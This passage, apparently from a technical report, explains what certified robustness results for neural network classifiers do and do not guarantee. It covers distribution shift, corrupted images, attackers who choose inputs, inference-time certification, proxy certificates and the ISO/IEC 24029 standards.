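Earlier proofs of this kind reached only 15 ReLU units. The new limit is about 500, but the difficulty depends on more than size. The activity network was the largest but among the fastest to verify, possibly because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to help verification. The box for the aircraft network was small, with three of the five inputs varying by only 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. By comparison, the smallest CIFAR-10 network in the epsilon-net experiments has 272,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs.

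A global proof can also cover no inputs if the classifier never reaches the required confidence τ. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest confidence level above which small networks are globally robust. On one set of census records, no valid input reached the level it found for the larger permitted changes. An assessor should therefore ask what share of real inputs exceeds τ.

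When enough inputs fall inside the box, the proof has an advantage over any sampling method because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. It remains valid if the distribution changes, as long as the inputs stay inside the box.

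## When deployment differs from the test distribution

Suppose that the 1,000 images in the running example come from a road camera. The camera took 700 of them by day, and 560 of these (80%) are correctly labelled and verified. Of the 300 night images, 60 (20%) are. Together they give the familiar 620, or 62%. If only 40% of the images in use are daytime images, certified accuracy in use is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%.

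The network and all 620 proofs are the same as before. The lower bound of 59.4% was calculated correctly, but it applies to a different mixture of day and night images from the one the camera records in use.

### Correcting for changed proportions

Certified accuracy in deployment is the sum of wᵢcᵢ over all groups, where wᵢ is group i's share of deployment inputs and cᵢ is its certified accuracy. An assessor can estimate the shares without labels, in this case from the times when the camera recorded its images.

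Each group needs its own allowance for sampling error. At 97.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds are 76.8% for day and 15.6% for night. Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, so certified accuracy in deployment is at least 0.4 × 76.8% + 0.6 × 15.6%, or about 40%. If the day and night shares are unknown, the assessor can rely only on the lower bound for the worst group, 15.6%.

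This correction assumes that night images in use resemble those in the test set. If every test night was dry, the 20% may not hold in rain. A group with no test images has no measured rate, so the safe choice is to count its rate as zero. If 5% of the images in use show snow and the test set has none, the 44% falls to 41.8%.

Drawing a new random sample from deployment inputs avoids these assumptions, because the statistical bounds apply to whatever distribution the sample comes from. But no such sample exists before deployment, and it goes out of date when conditions change. Le and Cao urge people who verify networks to use large and diverse sets of unseen data. Diverse data let an assessor estimate rates for more groups, but the overall percentage still depends on the proportions the collectors chose.

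Published benchmark results are a weak guide to any particular application. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not diverse enough for certification results on them to carry over to other datasets, and want researchers to present certificates as assurances tied to a specific threat, radius and data distribution.

### How far certified accuracy can fall

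A general bound needs no groups. Let D be the distribution of labelled images in testing and D′ the distribution in use, with certified accuracies c and c′. "Correctly labelled and verified" is an event, and the probability of an event can differ between D and D′ by at most their total variation distance. Therefore

c′ ≥ c − TV(D, D′).

In the camera example, the total variation distance is 0.3 if day and night images don't overlap and only their proportions change. The lower bound on certified accuracy is then 32%, while the actual value is 44%. Certified accuracy would fall by the full 30 points only if the shift replaced images that were all certified with images that were all uncertified.

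When certified accuracy is high, a different bound works better than the total variation bound. If no kind of input is more than B times as common in use as in testing, the uncertified share can grow by at most a factor of B. In the example, night images become twice as common, so B is 2 and the bound on certified accuracy in use is only 24%. But if 99% of the test distribution were certified, at least 98% would remain certified after the same shift, while the total variation bound would give 69%.

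For photographs, both quantities are very hard to estimate, because almost every image in a sample is unique. Total variation distance can also be large when nothing important has changed. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions have no inputs in common. A new camera that brightens every picture slightly might never produce an image that the old one could have. The bound would then be zero, even if the classifier got every picture right.

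### Shifts that certificates cover

Certificates cover this camera if the brightening stays within the radius. Suppose every image in use is drawn from the test distribution and then has each value changed by at most 2/255. If the premises of the theorem on perturbed distributions hold, accuracy in use is at least the certified accuracy over the test distribution.

That bound applies to ordinary accuracy in deployment. Certified accuracy at the same radius can still fall, because the shift uses up part of each certificate's radius.

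Many everyday changes are much larger than this. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving an image by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice but is a large change in L∞ or L2 for most images.

Kumar and colleagues replace the limit on each image with a limit on the average change. Their classifier alters each input at random, for example by adding Gaussian noise or shifting its colours, and labels the altered copy. If two images are close together, their altered copies have similar distributions, so the classifier is about equally likely to be right on both. Averaging over all pairs of original and shifted images gives a bound for the whole distribution. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an average L2 change of ε, accuracy changes by at most

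2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 8 percentage points. Because ε limits the average shift, some images may change by far more than 0.1 as long as others change less. The assessor still has to know that average, and the bound applies to the randomised classifier, whose accuracy may be lower to begin with. A bound for colour shifts doesn't cover fog, because changing the colour balance can't turn a clear picture into a foggy one.

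Another approach trains a generative model to imitate a particular kind of shift. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a competition benchmark that uses a generator to slant MNIST digits. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and must prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can make from a given digit within a set range.

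*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for 100 correctly classified images, with a 20-minute limit for each. For slanting, the verifier certified 76 images at a size of 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2. These proofs cover a realistic change that small L∞ regions miss, but they apply only to what the generator produces, so someone has to check that its slanted digits resemble real ones.

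### Estimating errors from an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine a profile with local robustness tests to estimate the probability λ that a classifier mislabels the next input. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

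λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. The calculation has the same form as the one for day and night, with many more groups. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single true label.
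2. Estimate the profile from a sample of unlabelled inputs by kernel density estimation, the method that Zhang and Sun used for CIFAR-10.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points in it. For an empty cell, use the classifier's most common answer at random points inside the cell. If a cell contains points with different labels, set its λᵢ to 1.
4. Draw random points in each remaining cell and count how many the classifier mislabels.
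5. Add up the products, combine the uncertainties and calculate an upper confidence bound on λ.

The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which each input is a point in a square. The team also made two similar datasets and tried a simplified version of the method on images.

| Data | Cells tested | Test error | Unweighted average of λᵢ | Estimate of λ | Upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
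| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Synthetic, few points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic, many points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | Not calculated |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | Not calculated |

On the Siemens data, the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because inputs are most common near the class boundary, where the classifier makes most of its errors.

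The first three estimates are probably too low. If the data come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, ordinary test error estimates the same probability λ. But for the dataset with few points, test error is almost ten times the estimate. A likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's most common answer as correct and so misses any cell where that answer is wrong. Such cells are more common when data are sparse, and the gap is smallest for the dataset with many points.

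The upper bounds may also be too low. They match the team's formula only if the values published as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the Siemens bound should be 0.88%. The formula also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

### Why the method struggles with images

The input space of CIFAR-10 images has far too many dimensions to divide into small cells and test each one. Zhao and colleagues instead used a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this smaller space into cells. They tested only the most probable cells, using regions around sample images from each. The CIFAR-10 run took about 43 hours, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

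Splitting each of the 16 numbers into only two ranges would give 65,536 cells, almost three times as many as the team tested. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the profile falls in the tested cells. For a cautious bound, the assessor would have to count all untested cells as errors.

The team lists several unsolved problems for images: how to estimate the profile accurately in so many dimensions, how to find the true label of a region without labelled data, how natural inputs are distributed inside a cell, how to find rare errors efficiently, and how to choose cells without bias.

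Certificates could in principle replace the random tests, since λᵢ = 0 for a correctly labelled cell that a verifier proves robust. Zhao and colleagues note that certified regions are usually smaller than their cells and suggest counting only the covered part as safe. A region half as wide as its cell covers a quarter of the cell in two dimensions but only 2^−3072 of it in 3,072 dimensions, where the certificate would have practically no effect on the estimate.

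The cell method also measures a different quantity from certified accuracy. An image with one extremely rare counterexample counts as a complete failure in certified accuracy but adds almost nothing to λ. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to robots and prefer λ for this reason, arguing that averages of worst-case results are often misleading because real applications tolerate some risk.

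As with random perturbations, that argument suits natural variation but not attackers. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) exclude malicious inputs because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe as a distribution. They also warn that the profile may differ from existing data and may change after deployment.

### Certified radii on corrupted images

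Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how randomized smoothing performs on images with defects such as noise, blur and fog. They calculated new certificates for the altered images. The table shows the average certified radius for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, where a misclassified image counts as a radius of zero.

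| Dataset | Original images | All corruptions | Noise and compression | Blur and distortion | Weather, brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

On ImageNet, weather and lighting changes reduced the average certified radius by 74%. Training with Gaussian noise prepares a network for fine-grained changes, but fog and frost alter broad areas of a picture. The certificates for the original images remain valid, but the corrupted images usually lie outside the certified regions.

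The average radius depends on both the share of images classified correctly and the radii of those images. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports figures that can be used to separate the two effects for a similar CIFAR-10 baseline. Between the mildest and most severe corruptions, the share of images classified correctly fell from 68.6% to 59.6%, and the average radius fell from 0.392 to 0.298. Dividing the average radius by the share classified correctly gives the average radius of the correctly classified images, which also fell, from 0.57 to 0.50.

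Different training can recover much of the loss. Sun, Mehra and their coauthors trained networks on images with artificial changes at fine and broad scales. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average radius rose to 0.460, almost the same as the baseline's on the original images. But an improvement on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. AutoAugment, a different training method, raised the average radius from 0.363 to 0.372 on the first set but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second.

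Certified accuracy on the original images is also a poor guide to which network will perform best under different conditions. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tested ordinary accuracy on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some kinds of corruption and greatly reduced it on others, and networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on the corrupted digits. An assessor who expects fog in deployment therefore has to test the network on foggy images.

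### Certificates on unfamiliar inputs

A certificate does not show that an input resembles the test data. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, by Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each. Moving far enough in almost any direction leads to an unbounded region, where the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing. For example, if a network with a single input x gives label A the score 2x and label B the score x + 3, the label changes at x = 3. At x = 1,000, the certified radius is therefore 997, even if every training input was below 10.

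Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so this theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Franco and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with small networks trained on German traffic signs. They measured how often a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one; chance would give 50%.

| Change to the images | Accuracy | Correct image has the larger radius |
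|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Slight blur | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Shrinking to between 10% and 100% of full size | 38.6% | 54.4% |

These results are for a network trained against attacks. On shrunken signs, the certified radius barely helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

In another experiment, the team gave traffic-sign networks pictures of other things and compared the certified radii with those for real signs. One network, trained to have low confidence on unrelated images, gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph a larger radius than a traffic sign about 81% of the time. Three networks without this training did so 40% to 45% of the time, only slightly less than chance.

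A simple confidence check worked well for recognising unfamiliar images with the network that had the extra training, ranking signs above CIFAR-10 photographs about 98% of the time. The network's low-confidence answers were probably very stable, and a certificate measures only stability. Franco and colleagues recommend using a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs alongside certificates.

### Attackers who choose the input

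Certified accuracy accounts for the worst allowed change to each image, but it is an average over test images. An attacker who can choose the image may therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests.

In the running example, the network misclassifies 60 images and the verifier refutes another 170, so at least 23% of inputs are open to attack. If an attacker submits five random images, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

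1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%.

If none of the 150 inconclusive images is robust, the chance rises to 91%. To keep it below 5%, about 99% of inputs would have to be both correctly classified and robust for five attempts, and 99.95% for 100 attempts.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. With a clean accuracy of 94%, this takes about 17 attempts on average. They add that a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. Certified training often lowers clean accuracy.

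Attackers can also choose the conditions. Someone who attacks the road camera only at night faces a certified accuracy of 20%. An attacker with a copy of the network can search for a vulnerable image in private and submit only that one. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help with such a search by showing where counterexamples cannot be, and they advise sharing certificates only with trusted users.

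Keeping the network secret offers limited protection, because different networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks with different methods and tried to certify each on 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. All six failed on 452 images, whereas independent failures would have produced almost no such overlap. Only 73 images had a certificate from exactly one network, so when five of the networks fail on an image, the sixth also fails about 97% of the time. An attacker could train several networks and use them to find images on which the secret network is likely to fail. Most of these images are vulnerable, since attacks succeeded on about nine in ten images without a certificate.

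Many attackers are not restricted to small changes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls adding a small change to a clean test image a "toy game" that is useful for basic research. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing case. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The team also tested an MNIST network that had withstood all known L∞ attacks at a radius of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around each digit. Lines drawn at random across the image fooled it after a median of six attempts.

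### When the average is the right figure

The average is appropriate when the attacker cannot choose the starting image and the harm adds up over many decisions. Someone who tampers with a camera's cable might be able to alter every frame slightly but not choose what the camera sees. If the changes stay within 2/255, certified accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of frames that the classifier still labels correctly.

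It also applies when an attacker needs one particular image to succeed. Suppose someone wants to get a specific photograph past a filter, and the photograph is in effect a random draw from the test distribution. The chance that it is vulnerable within the radius is between 23% and 38%, however many times the person tries. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example of someone who has to get an illegal stream of a boxing match past a copyright filter. But viewers will accept cropping and other large changes, so a small certified radius gives little protection there.

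An assessor can combine certified and clean accuracy to bound the overall accuracy of a system that faces occasional attacks of this kind. If attackers alter a random 10% of inputs and keep each change within the radius, overall accuracy in the running example is at least 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 62%, or 90.8%. An assessor can use the same calculation to judge whether a more robust network is worth some loss of clean accuracy. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a network trained to resist attacks was better than an ordinary one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers.

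## Certifying each input as it arrives

A developer can avoid extrapolating from test images by running the certifier inside the deployed system, a practice researchers call inference-time certification. For each input, the system computes a label and tries to certify it. It returns the label if certification succeeds, and otherwise withholds it and leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a human operator.

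Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, point out that when each input is certified as it arrives, a changed distribution can no longer cause a false sense of security, because every answer has its own certificate. The road camera's certified accuracy was 80% by day and 20% at night. If the camera certified each image, it would give far fewer answers at night, but each would have the same guarantee as a daytime answer.

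### Why the region around the received input is enough

The system receives an input x, which may be an altered copy of an original x₀ that the system does not have. A certificate at x guarantees that F gives the same output for every input within ε of x. Distance is the same in both directions, so if an attacker moved x₀ by at most ε to produce x, then x₀ is within ε of x and F(x) = F(x₀).

Mangal and colleagues state this as a theorem. They define a classifier F⊥ that returns F(x) if the certifier succeeds at x with radius ε, and otherwise returns ⊥, which stands for "no answer". The theorem is:

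if F⊥(x) ≠ ⊥, then x is not an adversarial example.

An adversarial example here is an input that an attacker made by changing an original by at most ε, and that the model labels differently from the original. The theorem requires a sound certifier but not a complete one, and it holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that some kinds of change are not symmetric. If an attacker can insert up to three words into a text, the certifier has to cover every way of deleting up to three words from the received text, because one of those deletions restores the original.

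The theorem also limits how often an attacker can cause wrong answers. If a change stays within the radius, any answer the system returns is the classifier's label for the original input, so it can be wrong only if the classifier already mislabels that input. In the running example, the classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 test images, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate is 7.4%. At 95% confidence, no attack within 2/255 can therefore produce wrong answers on more than 7.4% of inputs from the test distribution. Without the option to withhold answers, the assessor could guarantee only 59.4% accuracy under attack, so up to 40.6% of answers might be wrong.

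### Networks with a cheap built-in check

Most verifiers are too slow to certify each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that took up to five minutes per image and decided at most 80% of cases on a small network. They think randomized smoothing also requires too much computation, and recommend networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant instead.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built such a network with "no answer" as an additional output. Suppose the network gives its highest score, yⱼ, to label j, and the score for each label i can change by at most Kᵢ per unit of L2 distance. The score for "no answer" is the largest value, over all other labels i, of

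yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The "no answer" score is the highest score a competitor could reach within the radius, plus the most that label j could lose. The network returns j only if yⱼ is higher. For example, suppose "cat" scores 4.0, "dog" comes second with 2.5, and every K is 1. At a radius of 0.5, "no answer" scores 3.5, so the network returns "cat". At a radius of 1, "no answer" scores 4.5, so the network withholds its answer.

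The team calls a classifier globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or gives no answer for at least one. Certifying each answer at radius ε/2 is enough, because certified inputs with different labels must then be more than ε apart. A useful classifier can guarantee this for every pair of inputs only if it is allowed to leave some inputs unanswered.

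The bounds Kᵢ do not depend on the input, so the developer can calculate them once after training. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 36/255 took 0.4 seconds, or about 0.04 milliseconds per image. Randomized smoothing took 36,845.5 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds per image, but had higher certified accuracy, at 64.2% against 58.4%.

The method depends on how the network is trained. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 85.7% but a certified accuracy of 0.0%, because its Lipschitz bound was far too large. Leino and colleagues treated "no answer" as always wrong during training, which pushes the network towards answers it can certify. Clean accuracy fell to 77.0%. Hu and colleagues have since extended Lipschitz-based certification to networks with one to two billion parameters. A fast check still has to be sound, and Tobler and colleagues found faults in this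 certifier.

### Altered inputs can have valid certificates

Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate gives no information about whether someone attacked the input, because attacked inputs can be certified too. Their objection is correct and compatible with the theorem, as a simple example shows.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier labels inputs above 0 as A and inputs below 0 as B. With a radius of 1, the certifier succeeds on any input more than 1 away from 0.

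| Original | Received | Size of change | Result | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | A, certified | None |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | A, certified | None |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Withheld | The attack fails to produce a wrong answer |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Withheld | The attack blocks a correct answer |
| 5 | −2 | 7 | B, certified | The attack changes the answer |

If the attacker changes the original by at most 1, as the theorem assumes, every certified answer in the table matches the answer for the original, even when the attacker has moved 5 to 4.2. Cullen and colleagues don't assume this limit, so an attacker can move 5 to −2 and get a certified B. The certificate is valid because every input within 1 of −2 receives B.

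*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated an attack that changes an image by more than the certified radius, but in ways that are hard to notice, so that the network both mislabels the image and certifies the wrong label.

Some descriptions of inference-time certification claim too much. Lorenz and colleagues write that a certificate guarantees that nobody manipulated the input, but the change from 5 to 4.2 is a counterexample. Elsewhere they correctly say that it shows a certain class of manipulations could not have changed the outcome.

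The best argument for inference-time certification is that the system does not need to detect tampering that has no effect on its answer. The check also makes larger attacks harder. Without it, an attacker only has to move an input from 5 to just below 0, a change of slightly more than 5, whereas the check forces the attacker to move it below −1, a change of more than 6. In general, to obtain a wrong certified answer for a correctly classified original, the attacker must move the input at least ε further than the distance to the nearest change of label.

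The best argument against certifying inputs as they arrive is that the system has only the received input. It cannot measure how far that input is from the original, so it cannot check the theorem's assumption about that distance. An assessor needs evidence from outside the classifier, for example that an attacker can only add weak interference to a camera's signal. If users upload their own images, there may be no such limit. Cullen and colleagues also worry that users who don't understand this limitation will trust certified answers too much.

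A certified answer can also be wrong without any attack, because a certificate does not show that the answer is correct. If the verifier certifies 25 of the 60 misclassified images in the running example, the system returns those 25 wrong answers.

### The cost of withheld answers

With those 25 images, a system that certified each test image would answer 645 of the 1,000 and get 620 right. It would withhold the other 355 answers, although the classifier labels 320 of those images correctly. When nobody is attacking, withholding them raises the accuracy of the answers the system gives from 94.0% to 96.1%.

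On ImageNet, the leading network from Hu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. If uncertified answers were withheld, the network would give no answer on 15.8% of images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy doesn't include wrong answers that are certified, so the total share withheld could be between 15.8% and 58.8%. An assessor should also ask for the certified ratio, which is the share of inputs that would receive an answer.

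Mangal and colleagues hope that better training will reduce this drawback. They cite Leino's proof that for any data with well-separated classes, some function is accurate and robust at every data point, and a Lipschitz check on that function gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label. The proof does not show how to train a network to compute that function.

An attacker can also exploit the check to deny service. In the table, an attacker who can shift an input by at most 1 cannot change the label of the input 1.5, but can move that input to 0.7, where certification fails. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem affects every defence that checks local robustness, even with a complete verifier, and reports such attacks on leading certified networks.

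The original input needs a certified radius of 2ε to guarantee an answer under every attack within ε. A change of at most ε then leaves a radius of at least ε around the received input. For a Lipschitz-based network, the certifier will always find this remaining radius, because the gap between the scores can shrink no faster than the known rate.

With a check at 36/255, the best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues gives correct certified answers on 81.7% of unaltered images. Under attacks of up to 36/255, it is guaranteed to do so only on the 68.6% that it certifies at 72/255. Attacks of that size might therefore block correct answers on another 13.1% of images.

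Training cannot always remove this vulnerability. If two images with different labels both have a radius of 2ε, they must be more than 4ε apart. At the usual L∞ radius of ε = 8/255, 4ε is 0.125. The closest differently labelled training images that Yang and colleagues found were 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10 but 0.094 in SVHN. An attacker could therefore always block the answer for at least one image in that SVHN pair.

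Lorenz and colleagues describe another way to produce the same result. An attacker who tampers with the training data or the network can make the certifier fail on any input that contains a chosen mark. Tests on ordinary images do not reveal the problem because none of them contains the mark.

The consequences of withholding an answer depend on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a spam filter, which can wait, with a car that must detect obstacles in real time. At ten images per second, a camera that withholds 35.5% of its answers would send about 12,800 images an hour to the fallback, far too many for one person to review. If the fallback is a simpler classifier without certificates, an attacker can force the system to use it and then attack that classifier. An assessor therefore needs to know how accurate the fallback is and how many inputs it can handle.

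### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues try to reduce the computation smoothing needs so that it can run on every input. Their smoothing procedure evaluates the network 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. They replace the 1,950 evaluations with one, in a check they call a proxy certificate. The system adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold.

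A high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about the surrounding region, so the threshold has to come from data:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the distribution expected in use, none of them from the training data. The paper uses 200 to 500.
2. Run the full smoothing procedure on each. If it certifies an input, no attack within the radius can change that input's label.
3. Run the proxy on one noisy copy of each input and count the approvals among inputs that smoothing did not certify. Call this number k.
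4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) is below a limit, where n is the number of inputs collected.

The limit must be lower than the error rate the developer wants, because an attacker can make approval more likely. By the smoothing formula, a change of size r can raise an approval probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). If r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, keeping false approvals below 5% under attack requires a limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%. With 500 inputs, k can be at most 12.

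The result is a marginal guarantee, meaning that on average at most 5% of future inputs will lead the system to approve an answer that an attack has changed. The table shows results on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14 with ResNet-50, an older type of network.

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified or approved | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | For each input | 70.06% | 2,000 |
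| Proxy alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

The proxy check takes one evaluation and choosing the label takes the other 50, so the proxy alone, including the label, needs about 1/39 of the computation that smoothing does. With the proxy, 48.53% of images were both correctly labelled and approved, compared with 56.08% with smoothing. The Lipschitz-based network from Hu and colleagues reached 41.2% at about the same radius with a single evaluation, and its guarantee holds for each input.

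The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%, within the permitted 5%. This equals the difference between 72.35% and 70.06%, which indicates that the rate counts every image that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify. Some of those images may be robust.

The savings shrink as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29.01% of images, while smoothing certified 54.65%. A version that uses more computation for calibration does better at large radii and needs no extra computation in everyday use.

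### What an average guarantee leaves open

With smoothing, the chance of a false certificate is at most α for every input, including any that an attacker chooses. The proxy's 5% is an average over inputs, so its errors can concentrate on one kind of input. If 5% of a road camera's images show snow, the proxy could falsely approve all of them and still meet the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% in rare classes.

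The 5% is also a share of all inputs, while a user sees only the approved ones. The proxy approved 56.11% of the ImageNet images, so the measured 2.29% is about one in 25 approvals, and the permitted 5% would be one in 11.

The guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. In one test with a vision transformer, the measured rate was 5.79%. Larger calibration sets reduce such deviations.

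Proxy certificates also lose the main advantage of inference-time certification, a guarantee that does not depend on the distribution of inputs. If the camera moves to a snowier region, the old threshold may no longer keep false approvals below 5%. The developer can recalibrate on a few hundred recent images without labelling them, but has to notice the change first. Those images must also be unaltered, because the method assumes calibration inputs follow the same distribution as the originals.

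Attackers who choose which originals to alter break the same assumption, because they can choose inputs on which the proxy is least reliable. They can also try repeatedly. The system draws new noise for each submission, so if the proxy has a 5% chance of approving an altered image, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions succeeds is about 64%. With smoothing at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate in 20 attempts is at most 2%.

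Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy only where a known average error rate is tolerable, such as when auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

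## What standards and assurance arguments ask of the claim

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the international standard on formal proofs about neural networks, is the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It describes a three-step procedure in which an assessor defines the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically and runs a formal method. The method yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which correspond to the verifier outputs "verified", "refuted" and "inconclusive".

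According to Clause 5.1, a drawback of local robustness properties is that each guarantee is local to its test sample and does not extend to other samples in the dataset. In the running example, the 620 proofs therefore guarantee nothing about the other 380 test images or about new ones. Global properties hold for every possible input. Engineers can write them for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and an expected range. According to the clause, this is harder when single inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

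### Certified accuracy and the stability criterion

ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses "stability" for the extent to which a neural network's output stays the same as its inputs vary. Under clause 5.3.2, a stability criterion has to settle whether the output stays stable across the whole of a stated domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". For a classifier, it establishes whether a particular decision holds for every input in the domain. The standard recommends a stability criterion for any decision that a neural network makes.

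A certified accuracy of 62% does not meet such a criterion by itself, because it is a percentage over a set of examples. The proofs behind it can meet one, depending on how the assessor defines the domain.

| Domain | Does the decision hold throughout? |
|---|---|
| Every image the road camera might record | No, because different images need different labels |
| The region of radius 2/255 around one certified image | Yes, by proof |
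| The 620 certified regions, each with its own label | Yes, but the assessor chose them because they had passed |
| The regions around all 1,000 test images, each with its correct label | No, because the network misclassifies 60 of the images and has counterexamples near another 170 |

Defining the domain as the certified regions satisfies the wording of clause 5.3.2 but fits poorly with clause 5.2, which describes a domain by attributes of the environment. For example, a face-recognition camera's domain might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. Clause 5.2 also recommends a specification sufficient for the system to perform its intended task. A road camera that worked only inside 620 tiny regions would be useless because almost no new image would fall inside them.

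Clause 5.3.2 also states that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, and suits domains where the expected answer is known to be similar. For a certificate, that information is the premise that the true label stays constant within the radius. Comparisons between networks must use the same task, domain and objective. A comparison breaks this rule if each of two developers counts only the regions that their own network passed.

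ISO sells the full standard. The free preview includes the introduction, clauses 1 to 5, and clause 6 up to partway through 6.1.1.5, which covers transformer networks. It gives only headings for the rest of clause 6 and all of clause 7. Two of those headings, 7.3.2 on covering parts of the input domain and 7.5.2 on robustness on a domain of operation, bear directly on how to get from results at test points to a claim about use, so an assessor who wants to claim conformity needs the paid text.

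### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods and is still a draft. The text of 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), carries a notice that it may change and may not yet be referred to as an International Standard. The ISO/IEC project record gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists the project as under development.

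The draft requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and to justify them in the documentation. For tests of a known perturbation, the system counts as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. Suppose the developer and the assessor agree on a threshold of 39% and count an image as a failure unless the network labels it correctly and the verifier proves it robust. The running example has 380 failures in 1,000 images, or 38%, so it passes.

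That rule does not account for sampling error. A network with a true failure rate of 40% would pass the same test about a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 39%, the verifier would have to certify about 636 images instead of 620.

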